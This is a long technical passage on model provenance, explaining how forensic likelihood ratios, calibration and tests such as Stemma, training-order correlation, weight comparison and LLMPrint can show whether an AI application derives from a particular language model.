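Cllr is binary cross-entropy, a standard training objective in machine learning, calculated at even prior odds. Logistic regression with equal priors therefore finds the shift and scale that give the lowest Cllr on the calibration data.

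Barlow and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for a good Cllr. For comparison, Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, cites values of 0.021 for a system comparing the chemical composition of glass fragments and 0.163 for one comparing men's voices. Authorship methods usually do much worse. After calibration, LambdaG's Cllr ranged from 0.25 on chat logs to 0.89 on academic papers.

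### Why LambdaG's raw scores are too large

LambdaG's score has the form of a log LR, but its size is badly wrong. Nini and colleagues found that the Cllr of the raw scores was above 1 on all twelve of their collections, ranging from 1.6 to 18.0.

Barlow and colleagues blame the way LambdaG adds up tokens as if each were independent evidence. Someone who has opened one sentence with "However" will probably do so again, so the tenth occurrence should add much less than the first, but LambdaG counts it almost in full. The highest raw score, from a pair of news articles, was about 3,322. Read as a base-10 log likelihood ratio, that score would mean a likelihood ratio with more than 3,300 digits.

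An impostor could also exploit this. Barlow and colleagues mention Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie. He had noticed that she used many semicolons, and he used even more than she did. With LambdaG, every extra semicolon could have raised the score.

Two proposed corrections need no calibration data. N is the number of tokens in the disputed text, and V₁ is the number of distinct tokens that occur in it only once (hapax legomena). For the hapax correction, both counts come from the masked text.

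- Square-root correction: log LR = λ_G / √N
- Hapax correction: log LR = λ_G × V₁ / N

Suppose a text of 900 tokens has a raw score of 60 and contains 45 tokens that occur only once. The square-root correction gives a log10 LR of 60 / 30 = 2, or an LR of 100. The hapax correction gives a log10 LR of 60 × 45 / 900 = 3, or an LR of 1,000. With the same length and raw score, a more repetitive text would have fewer tokens that occur only once, so the hapax correction would give it a lower LR.

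The table compares the Cllr that Nini and colleagues reported for the raw scores with Barlow and colleagues' results for the three ways of adjusting those scores. It leaves out the emails and news articles, which Barlow and colleagues cleaned further before testing.

| Texts | Raw score | Logistic regression | Square root | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 2.00 | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
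| Amazon reviews | 1.60 | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.313 |
| Forum posts | 2.81 | 0.369 | 0.451 | 0.354 |
| Blogs | 2.97 | 0.412 | 0.486 | 0.409 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 2.03 | 0.459 | 0.579 | 0.474 |
| Question-and-answer posts | 5.72 | 0.509 | 0.533 | 0.508 |
| Film reviews | 2.71 | 0.658 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.87 | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| Travel reviews | 2.67 | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.780 |
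| Academic papers | 18.04 | 0.888 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

Barlow and colleagues used fifteen collections in all. They added tweets, text messages and a second set of emails, and varied the length of the texts in these three. With each collection weighted equally, the hapax correction did at least as well as logistic regression in 45.4% of tests, and the square-root correction in 25.2%. When the hapax correction did worse, its Cllr was within 5% of the better method's more than half the time. It failed on text messages when the candidate's known writings came to only about 100 tokens.

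These simple formulas do surprisingly well, and Barlow and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. One reason is probably that LambdaG already scores most same-author pairs above 0 and most different-author pairs below it, so its scores need scaling but little shifting. Stemma's score runs from 0 to 1 and has no natural neutral point, so these corrections would not work for it.

The problem of counting the same evidence repeatedly carries over to models. Stemma's 160 answers come from only 40 questions. Suppose a derivative of M repeats M's mistake 80% of the time, an unrelated model repeats it 30% of the time, and the suspect repeats it in 120 of the 160 answers. Someone who treated the answers as independent would multiply 120 factors of 0.8/0.3 by 40 factors of 0.2/0.7 and get an LR of about 10²⁹.

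Counting each question only once would reduce this to about 22 million. That is still far too high, because an unrelated model that shares one of M's mistakes is more likely to share others. Stemma reports only the share of matching answers, without multiplying probabilities this way. An examiner would then have to calibrate that share.

### How much calibration data is enough?

A simulation based on Amazon reviews suggests that authorship systems need data from only fairly few authors to convert scores into LRs. With five or ten authors, Cllr fluctuated a lot between random draws, but with 40 to 60 it was nearly as low and as stable as with 720. The number of authors had much less effect on how well the system separated same-author from different-author pairs, so most of the trouble with small samples came from poor calibration.

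However, the simulation may be too optimistic because it drew its scores independently. It compared every author with every other, so 40 authors supplied 1,560 different-author scores, and real scores are not independent when the same author appears in many pairs.

Barlow and colleagues had less success with small samples. They calibrated LambdaG on 40 pairs of texts for the second email collection and 60 for the tweets, with no author in more than two pairs. Logistic regression often did extremely well on long texts, with a Cllr below 0.005 in some tests, but in a few others it rose above 1. Barlow and colleagues suspect overfitting. If the scores of same-author and different-author pairs don't overlap in a small calibration set, the fitted line can become very steep, and a single mistake on new data then adds a large penalty to Cllr.

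For language models, the equivalent of an author is probably a family of models rather than a single model, since fine-tunes of the same base behave mostly alike. The Stemma evaluation has seven families, which is closer to the five or ten authors that gave unstable results than to the 40 that gave stable ones.

### Which unrelated pairs should count?

The examiner also has to decide how to build the different-source pairs, a choice known as anchoring. Barlow and colleagues describe three options, which would work as follows for models:

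- Source anchoring compares M with many unrelated suspects. It shows how often an unrelated application would resemble M this much.
- Trace anchoring compares the suspect application with many unrelated source models. It shows how often this application would resemble a model it does not come from.
- The examiner can also use only pairs that involve neither M nor the suspect, which shows how often unrelated models resemble each other in general.

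The options can give different LRs for the same score. Source anchoring will reveal whether M's mistakes are unusually common, but pairs without M will not. Trace anchoring will reveal whether the suspect resembles nearly every model. The test by Nikolić and colleagues is trace-anchored in this sense, because it compares the suspect's agreement with M to its agreement with other models. Barlow and colleagues report little evidence on which option is best for authorship, and nobody seems to have compared them for models.

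The false positive rate of 1% in the Stemma evaluation is an average over 672 unrelated pairs, made up of 14 source models with 48 unrelated suspects each. Even if none of a source's 48 suspects scored above the threshold, the false positive rate for that source could be as high as 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and that assumes the 48 are independent.

Whichever anchoring the examiner chooses, the pairs should resemble the case, as *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires. If the suspect is a chatbot with a long system prompt, the calibration models should also have one. Ideally, the related pairs would also involve about as much fine-tuning as the suspect has had.

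### What a single score leaves out

Calibration can correct the size of an LR, but it can't restore information that the score has discarded. Vergeer distinguishes score-based LRs, which are based on the probability of a given degree of similarity, from feature-based LRs, which are based on the probability of the measurements themselves. Suppose two disputed letters are equally similar to a candidate's writing, one because of rare habits and the other because of common ones. If the score measures only similarity, both letters get the same LR, although the rare habits are better evidence.

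LambdaG largely avoids this because its score already accounts for how typical each token is. Stemma does so only partly, because it selects rare mistakes but then counts every match equally. Two suspects that each repeat 70% of the mistakes get the same score, even if one repeats the rarest ones.

Feature-based LRs are harder to produce because they need a realistic statistical model of all the measurements together. Vergeer trained a neural network as such a model for glass fragments. Its Cllr was on average 4.5 times lower than that of earlier feature-based systems, but still 1.5 times higher than that of an existing state-of-the-art system. In practice, a calibrated score may therefore be the better choice, even though it discards some information.

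### Converting a published error rate

Studies of model provenance usually report error rates rather than LRs, but a reader can calculate an LR for a yes-or-no result. Zhang and colleagues report that Stemma finds 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. If the evidence is simply that the suspect scored above the threshold, then

LR = 0.878 / 0.01 ≈ 88

A score below the threshold is evidence against a relationship. Its LR is (1 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.12, so it divides the odds of a relationship by about eight.

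What an LR of 88 means for a particular product depends on the prior odds:

| Situation | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that the suspect is related to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is one of 21 equally plausible base models | 1 to 20 | 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| A licensor scans 1,001 products, one of which uses M | 1 to 1,000 | 0.088 to 1 | 8% |

The second result is low, even with a false positive rate of only 1%, because about ten of the 1,000 products that don't use M will score above the threshold by chance. The one product that does use M has an 88% chance of scoring above it. Most flagged products will therefore not use M, so a licensor who scans a whole market and accuses every company whose product is flagged will mostly accuse the wrong ones.

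For the same reason, a published precision does not apply to other situations. If Stemma flagged 86 related and six unrelated pairs, its precision was 93% in an evaluation where about one in eight pairs was related. In Nikolić and colleagues' larger collection, 383 of the 531 models had a known parent, so their precision figures would probably be lower for a set of products that seldom use any of the listed models.

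Further evidence can make up for low prior odds. If a different test with an LR of 88 also flagged the product, the probability in the second row would rise from 8% to about 89%. Multiplying the two LRs is only valid if the tests are independent given each hypothesis, though. Running Stemma twice would add little, and two different tests could both go wrong because M and an unrelated model share training data. An examiner can allow for the overlap by fitting one logistic regression to both scores:

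log LR = α + β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂

The LR of 88 also applies only to the hypotheses that the evaluation tested, which concern M's family rather than M itself. If M's siblings score above the threshold as often as its descendants do, the LR for a descendant against a sibling is 1. The percentages in the table assume that the suspect is either related to M or entirely unrelated, so they leave out models distilled from M's answers.

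Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. The posterior odds support this warning even if the published error rates are exactly right.

### How uncertain is the LR of 88?

The LR depends mainly on the number of false positives, which was at most six. With exactly six, the false positive rate is 0.9% and the LR is 98. If another sample of the same size happened to produce three, the LR would be 197, and with twelve it would be 49.

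If all of the pairs were independent, the standard error of the natural log of the LR would be

√(1/86 − 1/98 + 1/6 − 1/672) = 0.41

and the 95% confidence interval around 98 would run from about 44 to 219. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the term 1/6.

The pairs are not independent, however, because the unrelated pairs come from 21 combinations of families, with 32 pairs from each. If false positives within a combination have a correlation of just 0.1, and missed pairs within a family do too, a standard correction for clustered data widens the interval to about 20 to 500. At prior odds of 1 to 20, the probability that the suspect is related to M could then be anywhere from about 50% to 96%.

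The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption and could well be higher, and the formula is rough when there are so few false positives. If all six false positives came from one combination of families, the main question would be how often a new combination behaves like that one, and 21 combinations are too few to answer it precisely. Testing more independent families would improve the estimate much more than testing more fine-tunes of the same seven bases.

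### Why other statistics are not LRs

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some null hypothesis is true. It differs from the denominator of an LR because it includes the probability of more extreme results. It also doesn't take H₁ into account. If a result would occur for 1% of unrelated models and 2% of derivatives, it is rare under H₂, but its LR is only 2.

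The null hypothesis may also differ from H₂. In Nikolić and colleagues' test, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees equally often with M and with a comparison model, which is how the two separately trained Pythia models could get a tiny p-value. An examiner could still treat the p-value as a raw score and calibrate it by checking how often known derivatives and known unrelated models produce values that small.

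An AUC describes how well a test ranks pairs overall, not how strong the evidence from a particular score is. When every model received plain text, next-token agreement had a higher AUC than Stemma. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a score above the threshold had an LR of about 82 for next-token agreement and 90 for Stemma.

The difference was more striking when each model received its usual format. Next-token agreement then ranked pairs little better than guessing, but it still detected 19.4% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. A score above that threshold, though rare, therefore has an LR of about 19.

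An equal error rate describes a test at only one threshold. Bruckner's equal error rate of 7.3% for one-word answers implies an LR of 0.927 / 0.073, or about 13, for a match, but this is an average over all matches. A pair far above the threshold should have a much higher LR, and one just above it may have an LR close to 1. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) accordingly uses Cllr as its main measure and gives equal error rates only for reference.

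### Nobody seems to report Cllr for models

No study of model provenance appears to have reported Cllr. Zhang and colleagues report the AUC, the AUC restricted to low false positive rates, the share of related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate, and d′, the distance between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs in standard deviations. Shifting and scaling all the scores would leave these four measures unchanged, so none of them measures calibration.

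The published results allow a rough estimate of Stemma's Cllr. If Stemma gave an LR of 98 to every pair above the threshold and 0.12 to every pair below it, its Cllr on the 770 pairs would be about 0.31, which is comparable to LambdaG's better results. But the threshold and both LRs were derived from those same pairs, so their Cllr would probably be higher on new families. Using the full score instead of a yes-or-no result might lower it.

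A proper test would be fairly easy, since Zhang and colleagues have released their code and used public models. To test a pair of models from different families, an examiner could fit the calibration on the other five families, which supply 70 related and 320 unrelated pairs. Repeating this for all 21 pairs of families would give every unrelated pair of models an LR from a calibration that had seen neither family. For related pairs, the examiner would need to leave out only one family. The resulting Cllr would show whether an LR of 88 can be taken at face value for a new family, although the answer would be uncertain with only seven families.

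## What do open weights allow that a person's writings do not?

A linguist may have only a few letters by the candidate. LambdaG estimates from them how likely the candidate was to write each word, using smoothing to allow for wording that the letters don't contain. When the candidate is an open-weight model, M, its weights determine the probability of every token in every context, so the examiner can calculate how likely M was to produce a particular answer. The examiner can also run M to get as many more answers as the case requires.

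### Computing the numerator

To calculate the probability of a disputed answer, the examiner feeds M the prompt followed by the answer, reads off the probability of each token in the answer, and multiplies these probabilities. M processes all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one, which is often three to five times as fast, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

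If the application runs M unchanged and the examiner knows the exact prompt and sampling settings, this product is the numerator of the LR. The settings alone can sometimes rule M out. If the software only picks from the 50 most probable tokens, an answer that contains the 60th has probability zero.

M's weights give the numerator of the LR, but the denominator has to come from other models. Suppose M gives a 300-token answer a probability of 10⁻⁹⁵, and three comparison models give it 10⁻¹⁰⁴, 10⁻¹¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹². If those three are the only alternatives and are equally plausible, the denominator is their average, about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵, and the LR is about 3 billion. This LR needs no calibration. Each token's probability takes the earlier tokens into account, so a repeated habit doesn't count as new evidence every time it appears, whereas in LambdaG it does.

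But the figure of 3 billion holds only for this closed set. A private model that isn't on the list might have given the answer a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴. The numerator also applies only if the application runs M itself. A fine-tune of M has its own probabilities, which the examiner can't compute without the fine-tune's weights.

An unknown prompt turns the numerator into a weighted average over all the prompts that the operator might have used:

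p(answer | M) = Σ p(prompt) × p(answer | prompt, M)

If an examiner lists 1,000 equally plausible system prompts, the text's average probability across them is at least a thousandth of its probability under the real prompt, provided the real prompt is on the list. Otherwise there is no such lower limit, and a system prompt several pages long is unlikely to be on the list. The examiner also has to average over prompts for the comparison models, because choosing the most favourable prompt for M alone would inflate the LR.

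A wrong temperature can cause as large an error. Suppose an application at T = 0.5 chooses 100 times between the two tokens in the earlier example, which have scores of 2 and 1, and picks the higher-scoring one 88 times. An examiner who assumes T = 1 will get a numerator about 760 times too small. With 1,000 choices in the same proportions, the numerator will be more than 10²⁸ times too small. Trying several temperatures and averaging the results limits the loss in the same way as using a list of prompts.

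Rounding errors make the result slightly inexact even when the examiner knows everything. Computers round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change with the hardware and the server's load. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of a Qwen model with greedy decoding produced 80 different answers.

A cooperating operator can remove most of the remaining randomness by disclosing the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Most software draws a random number for each token, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds the result to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. With scores of 2 and 1, random numbers of 0.3 and 1.6, and T = 1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so it picks the second token. An examiner with the same seed gets the same random numbers. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of the examiner's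 tokens then matched the provider's exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had quantised the model to 4 bits.

A company accused of secretly using M has no reason to disclose a seed, but a customer could require it in a contract. Without a seed, the examiner can still compare the application's answers with a large sample from M. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this, assuming that both use the same sampling settings. These methods check whether the application runs M exactly as specified. A mismatch might come from an unrelated model, a fine-tune of M or just a different system prompt, so the methods are more useful to a customer who has paid for M than to a licensor.

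### Log-perplexity tests

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, propose a test that needs no list of alternatives. It compares how surprising the text is to M with how surprising M's own choices would have been at the same points. The first quantity is the log-perplexity and the second is the average entropy:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(xₙ)

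average entropy = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_y pₙ(y) ln pₙ(y)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₙ is the token at position n, and y runs over the whole vocabulary. If M wrote the text at T = 1, the log-perplexity and average entropy should be nearly equal. Suppose M gives one token a probability of 73% and another 27% at every position, so the average entropy is 0.58. A text by M will use the likelier token about 73% of the time and have a log-perplexity of about 0.58. A writer who uses both tokens equally often will produce a text with a log-perplexity of 0.81. The test attributes the text to M if its log-perplexity and average entropy differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

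Radvand and colleagues prove that both kinds of error become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer. Let d be the smallest gap between log-perplexity and entropy that any other source would produce on average. For a version of the test that limits the influence of very improbable tokens, with the tolerance set to d/2, the probability of each kind of error is at most

2 exp(−N d² / 95.4)

If d is 1, both error rates stay below 1% with 506 tokens and below 0.1% with 726. The required length grows quickly as the gap shrinks. The 1% guarantee takes about 2,000 tokens if d is 0.5 and about 50,000 if d is 0.1.

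The guarantee against false accusations therefore depends on an assumption about every other possible source, which the examiner cannot check for undisclosed models. Some sources very different from M violate it. If M gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, either choice is equally surprising. Text from a model that always picks the first token will then have the same log-perplexity as M's text, even though it looks nothing like it.

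When the candidate models are known, Radvand and colleagues use a simpler rule that attributes the text to the model that gives it the lowest log-perplexity. They tested it on 300-token texts in which Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen continued the openings of news and Wikipedia articles. No model's false positive rate was above 2%. The rule missed at most 4% of the texts by Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen, but 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts.

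They attribute this to the difficulty of telling Llama 3 from Llama 2, which is from the same family. This is plausible, since related models should give similar probabilities, but the false positive rates suggest that it is only part of the explanation. On the news texts, Llama 3 was the only model whose texts the rule missed, and Llama 2 and Falcon had the same false positive rate. The rule therefore seems to have attributed about half of the missed texts to Falcon, which is unrelated to Llama 3. Differences in how the models split text into tokens might also matter, because the theory assumes that the compared models use the same tokens.

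The version without a list of candidates also did well, detecting 72% to 100% of M's texts at a false positive rate of at most 1%. However, people wrote all the texts that weren't by M. For a suspect application, the alternative to M is usually another language model, which is probably much harder to rule out. In another experiment, Radvand and colleagues calculated the same score with a small Falcon model to recognise texts by 11 other models. It detected 82.5% of the unedited texts at a false positive rate of 5%. A text can evidently fit M's probabilities fairly well just because some language model wrote it.

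The same paper gives an idea of how much the weights help. It also reports results for the test without the exact probabilities, estimating them instead from 10, 100 or 1,000 samples drawn from the model at every position in the text. The table shows the share of Llama 3's texts that the test detected at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

| Probabilities | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
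| Exact | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| 1,000 samples per token | 89% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 samples per token | 86% | 22% | 100% |
| 10 samples per token | 78% | 2% | 100% |

For Wikipedia texts, even 1,000 samples per token were a poor substitute for the exact values. A linguist has far less data, because nobody can make a person continue the same sentence 1,000 times.

### Testing for the order of the training data

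The tests so far can't separate derivation from shared training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to do so by using something that only one training run has, the random order in which its examples came up. Models memorise what they saw late in training better than what they saw early. *Position* (2026) recounts that the first experiments on this, with the Pythia models, found no effect of order, but that later studies with better methods did. A model derived from M should therefore give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that M saw last. The test works like this:

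1. Draw a random sample of M's training examples and note when each one came up.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the suspect gives to each example.
3. Subtract the log-probability from an independent reference model, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these differences and the training order.
5. Work out how often a random order would give a correlation at least as high. This is the p-value.

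Suppose there are only four examples and the differences, from first to last, are −0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.3. The rank correlation is 0.8. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the samples are much larger. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

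The p-value is exact because the developer shuffled the data. If the suspect is unrelated to M's training run, every order of that data is equally likely, whatever data the suspect learned from. This matters for the two versions of Pythia-1.4b, on which the next-token agreement test failed.

| Model | Relation to Pythia-1.4b | Share of prompts with the same next token | p-value from training order |
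|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b | Identical | 1.0000 | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | Independent, nearly the same data | 0.7976 | 0.96 |
| pythia1.4B-finetuned-on-lamini-docs | Fine-tune | 0.7714 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI develops OLMo, a family of open models, and also publishes the training data. The researchers report p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, though their detailed results seem to show seven exceptions. The test failed on two fine-tunes of Pythia-1.4b, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.64, and gave only weak evidence on a third, with a p-value of 0.03. All three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Models trained on neither of the two Pythia orders all had p-values above 0.1.

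### What the training-order test needs

The main obstacle is that the test requires the training data in its original order. Developers who keep their data secret can run the test themselves, but a court might want an independent examiner to repeat it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The examiner must also be sure that the order is genuine. A dishonest licensor could query the suspect first, sort the examples by the probabilities it gives them, and present the result as the training order. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the order when the model comes out would prevent this, since any later change to the order would change the hash.

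The test also needs the suspect's probabilities, which a finished application rarely exposes. The examiner can estimate them by giving the suspect the start of a training example and checking whether its next token matches the original. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on OLMo-7B with 3 million openings of 16 tokens each. One query per opening gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four queries per opening gave 0.0000006. Rough estimates are therefore good enough, but the test takes millions of queries. The experiment used a base model that continues plain text, and a chat template might disrupt this test as it did next-token agreement.

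Querying a commercial service would cost an estimated $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The number of queries is a bigger problem than the money, because by the same calculation it is about 56 million, which few operators would miss.

### Using only the suspect's text

Kuditipudi and colleagues also developed two variants that need no queries, for cases where the examiner has only text that the suspect has already produced.

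One variant looks for phrases of up to eight tokens that the text shares with M's training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. Its stated requirement is several hundred thousand tokens, but the results for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model suggest that it can need more: the median p-value was 0.3 at 640,000 tokens, 0.025 at 1.28 million and 0.002 at 6.4 million. The variant might suit a study of how much text on a social network comes from M, but an examiner will seldom have that much text from one application.

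The other variant needs only a few hundred tokens, but someone has to repeat part of M's training. The examiner takes a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved shortly before the end of training, and runs the last 1–10% of training again several times with the remaining data in a new random order. This produces "twins" that have seen the same data as M but finished in a different order. If the suspect's text comes from M, it should be more probable under M than under the twins:

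z = (log-probability under M − average under the twins) / standard deviation of the twins

For example, if the log-probability is −610 under M and −616, −618, −618 and −620 under four twins, the twins' values have a mean of −618 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so z is 4.9.

The twins come close to the ideal comparison model and take far less compute than a second full training run. In experiments with tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens.

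The evidence for larger models is weaker. The developers of OLMo 2 had released three versions of the model that finished training on the same data in different orders, so Kuditipudi and colleagues could use one as M and the other two as twins. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.0014. But the calculation treats z as normally distributed, and two twins give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If M and its twins vary in the same way, a z that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so a real case would need more twins.

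### What a tiny p-value leaves open

The null hypothesis of the training-order test is that the suspect is independent of M's training run. Rejecting it is strong evidence against H₂ but doesn't establish H₁, because a model distilled from M also depends on that run, through M's answers. It is unclear whether enough of the training order survives distillation for the test to detect it, since the fine-tunes in the experiments all started from the base model's own weights.

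Siblings, the other models fine-tuned from the same base, pose a similar problem. If M is itself a fine-tune of a base model B, most of its training data is B's, and every descendant of B should show traces of the order in which B was trained on that data. The examiner could instead use the order of M's own fine-tuning data, which its siblings were not trained on, but there is much less of that data, so the test would probably have less power.

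EleutherAI trained the Pythia models of different sizes on the same data in the same order, so a fine-tune of Pythia-6.9b will also have a tiny p-value when the examiner tests it against Pythia-1.4b. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ is also not equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 100 million.

### If the company discloses its weights

A company might hand over its weights to refute an accusation, or because a court or a contract requires it. The examiner can then compare the parameters directly, so prompts, temperatures and filters no longer affect the comparison.

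*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes another test that gives exact p-values. A model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute one number. The units' numbering is arbitrary and depends on the weights' random values before training. The test pairs each unit in M with the most similar unit in the suspect. If the suspect comes from M, unit 1 will usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the two models started from different random values, the paired units' numbers will match only by chance.

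Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

The null hypothesis of the test on weights is that the two models started from independent random weights, so a distilled model counts as independent. The test therefore complements the training-order test. A tiny p-value from the weights rules out distillation as the only connection, but the other model could still be a sibling of M, meaning one that started from the same random weights.

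A company that wants to hide the connection can renumber the hidden units before it hands over the weights. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats the exact test. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that first realigns the units. This version doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models behaved much like exact p-values. It can also locate the parts of a model that come from another, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build Llama 3.2-3B.

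*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method that compares quantities renumbering doesn't affect. It multiplies pairs of weight matrices from the model's attention layers, so that a reordering or rescaling of one matrix cancels against the matching change in the other. It then calculates each product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Fine-tuning mostly changes the small singular values, so GhostSpec compares the large ones.

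On 55 pairs of models, the better of its two scores reached an F1 of 0.987, where 1 is perfect. That F1 uses the best possible threshold for those pairs, so it is likely to be somewhat lower on new ones. Llama 2 scored 0.98 against its fine-tune Vicuna and 0.89 against a version that other researchers had cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. It scored 0.00 against a Qwen model but 0.50 against OPT-6.7b, though it is related to neither. An examiner would still have to calibrate such scores.

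Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, look for traces of a model's random starting weights in its behaviour. They feed the two models being compared thousands of inputs made of random numbers, and find the outputs to which both give the lowest values on average. They then check whether the values of these outputs rise and fall together in the two models from one input to the next. The correlations were very weak but statistically significant between each of four trained models and its own untrained starting point (p < 0.01), and they persisted when training continued on other data.

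Unlike the training-order test, SeedPrints can separate models that differ only in their random starting weights and were trained on the same data in the same order. But an examiner can't put random numbers into a chatbot in place of words, so this method also requires the company's cooperation.

### Making known derivatives

An examiner with M's weights can also create test cases by fine-tuning M on 50 different sets of examples, quantising some of the results, merging others, and putting each behind a system prompt like the one the suspect application seems to have. Running the test on all of them shows how derivatives of M score, which is half of what calibration requires. A linguist can sometimes ask a candidate for new writing samples, but the candidate may disguise their style, and the linguist cannot create versions of the candidate with slightly different life histories.

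Researchers already do this on a smaller scale. Kuditipudi and colleagues used later checkpoints of Pythia as stand-ins for fine-tunes, and fine-tuned their story models by different amounts. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using answers they generated themselves on trusted hardware. They included several types of processor so that harmless differences between machines would not look suspicious. This made the test less sensitive, and for one Qwen model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became harder to detect. Calibration samples that cover more of what an honest operator might do will generally make a test less sensitive.

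Calibration also needs unrelated models, which are much harder to supply than derivatives because an examiner can't quickly make independent model families. The twins from partial retraining can't serve as unrelated models, since they share most of their training with M and are therefore siblings. Testing more derivatives doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 45 of 50 home-made derivatives score above a threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 78% to 97%, and with 450 out of 500 it narrows to between 87% and 93%. The narrower interval hardly improves the LR if the false positive rate still comes from only a few model families, as Stemma's does.

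The derivatives also reflect the examiner's guesses about what the company did. If the examiner fine-tunes M on 10,000 examples and the company used 10 million, the estimated detection rate will probably be too high. The examiner could calculate separate LRs for light and heavy fine-tuning, and should choose the recipes before seeing the suspect's score. An examiner can afford to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model 50 times, but few could do the same with a model as large as Kimi K3.

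The most useful models for an examiner to make may be those that fit neither hypothesis. The examiner can train an unrelated model on M's answers to get a distillate, or fine-tune M's parent to get a sibling, and then run the same test on them. If 90% of derivatives but only 30% of distillates score above the threshold, a score above it has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 3 for derivation against distillation. That is weak evidence, even if the LR against an unrelated model is in the thousands.

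## Does the test still work after the suspect fine-tunes the model?

A linguist can estimate how much a candidate's style varies by collecting more of the candidate's writing. People write differently in text messages and academic papers, but samples of each show roughly how much their habits shift, and few people can go far beyond that range at will. A company that downloads M, however, can choose how much to change it, from an hour of fine-tuning to months of further training. Every test of derivation relies on the suspect's model still resembling M, and the examiner usually doesn't know how much further training the company did.

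Existing tests recognise most ordinary fine-tunes and quantised copies. There is much less evidence on models that someone has changed heavily.

### Probes designed to survive fine-tuning

LLMPrint, the method of Hu and colleagues, uses probes that should keep working after the model changes. Each probe makes M choose between two words of the same kind, such as two animals or two colours. It begins with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and continues with 20 tokens that an algorithm adjusts until they make the following quantity small:

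loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + 0.5 |d| + max(0, ln S − z)

z is M's score for the first word, d is that word's lead over the second, and S is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all other tokens. The first term rewards a lead for the first word and the second penalises a large gap. Together they are smallest when d is 0, so the algorithm searches for prompts on which M gives the two words nearly equal scores. There is no particular reason to expect unrelated models to favour the same word on those prompts. The third term becomes zero once the first word is at least as probable as all tokens outside the pair combined, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to make the model output a third word.

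The second word is essential. A version of the test that checked only whether the suspect produced a single target word detected 99% of the models derived from Llama 3 8B but also wrongly flagged 86% of the unrelated ones.

For the full test, the examiner prepares 300 word pairs, runs each probe on the suspect 100 times and records which word the suspect outputs more often. The score is the share of pairs on which the suspect's preference matches M's. The threshold is the average score of 13 unrelated models plus 1.64 standard deviations, which about 5% of unrelated models would exceed if their scores were normally distributed.

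Hu and colleagues first tested 463 post-trained models (fine-tuned in some way) and 230 quantised ones, derived from five source models. They later added two larger source models, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS. The table shows how many derived models the test identified from text answers alone.

| Source model | Post-trained models found | Quantised models found |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 104 of 120 (87%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
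| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98 of 102 (96%) | 56 of 63 (89%) |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 92 of 103 (89%) | 63 of 64 (98%) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 85 of 90 (94%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 45 of 48 (94%) | 56 of 69 (81%) |
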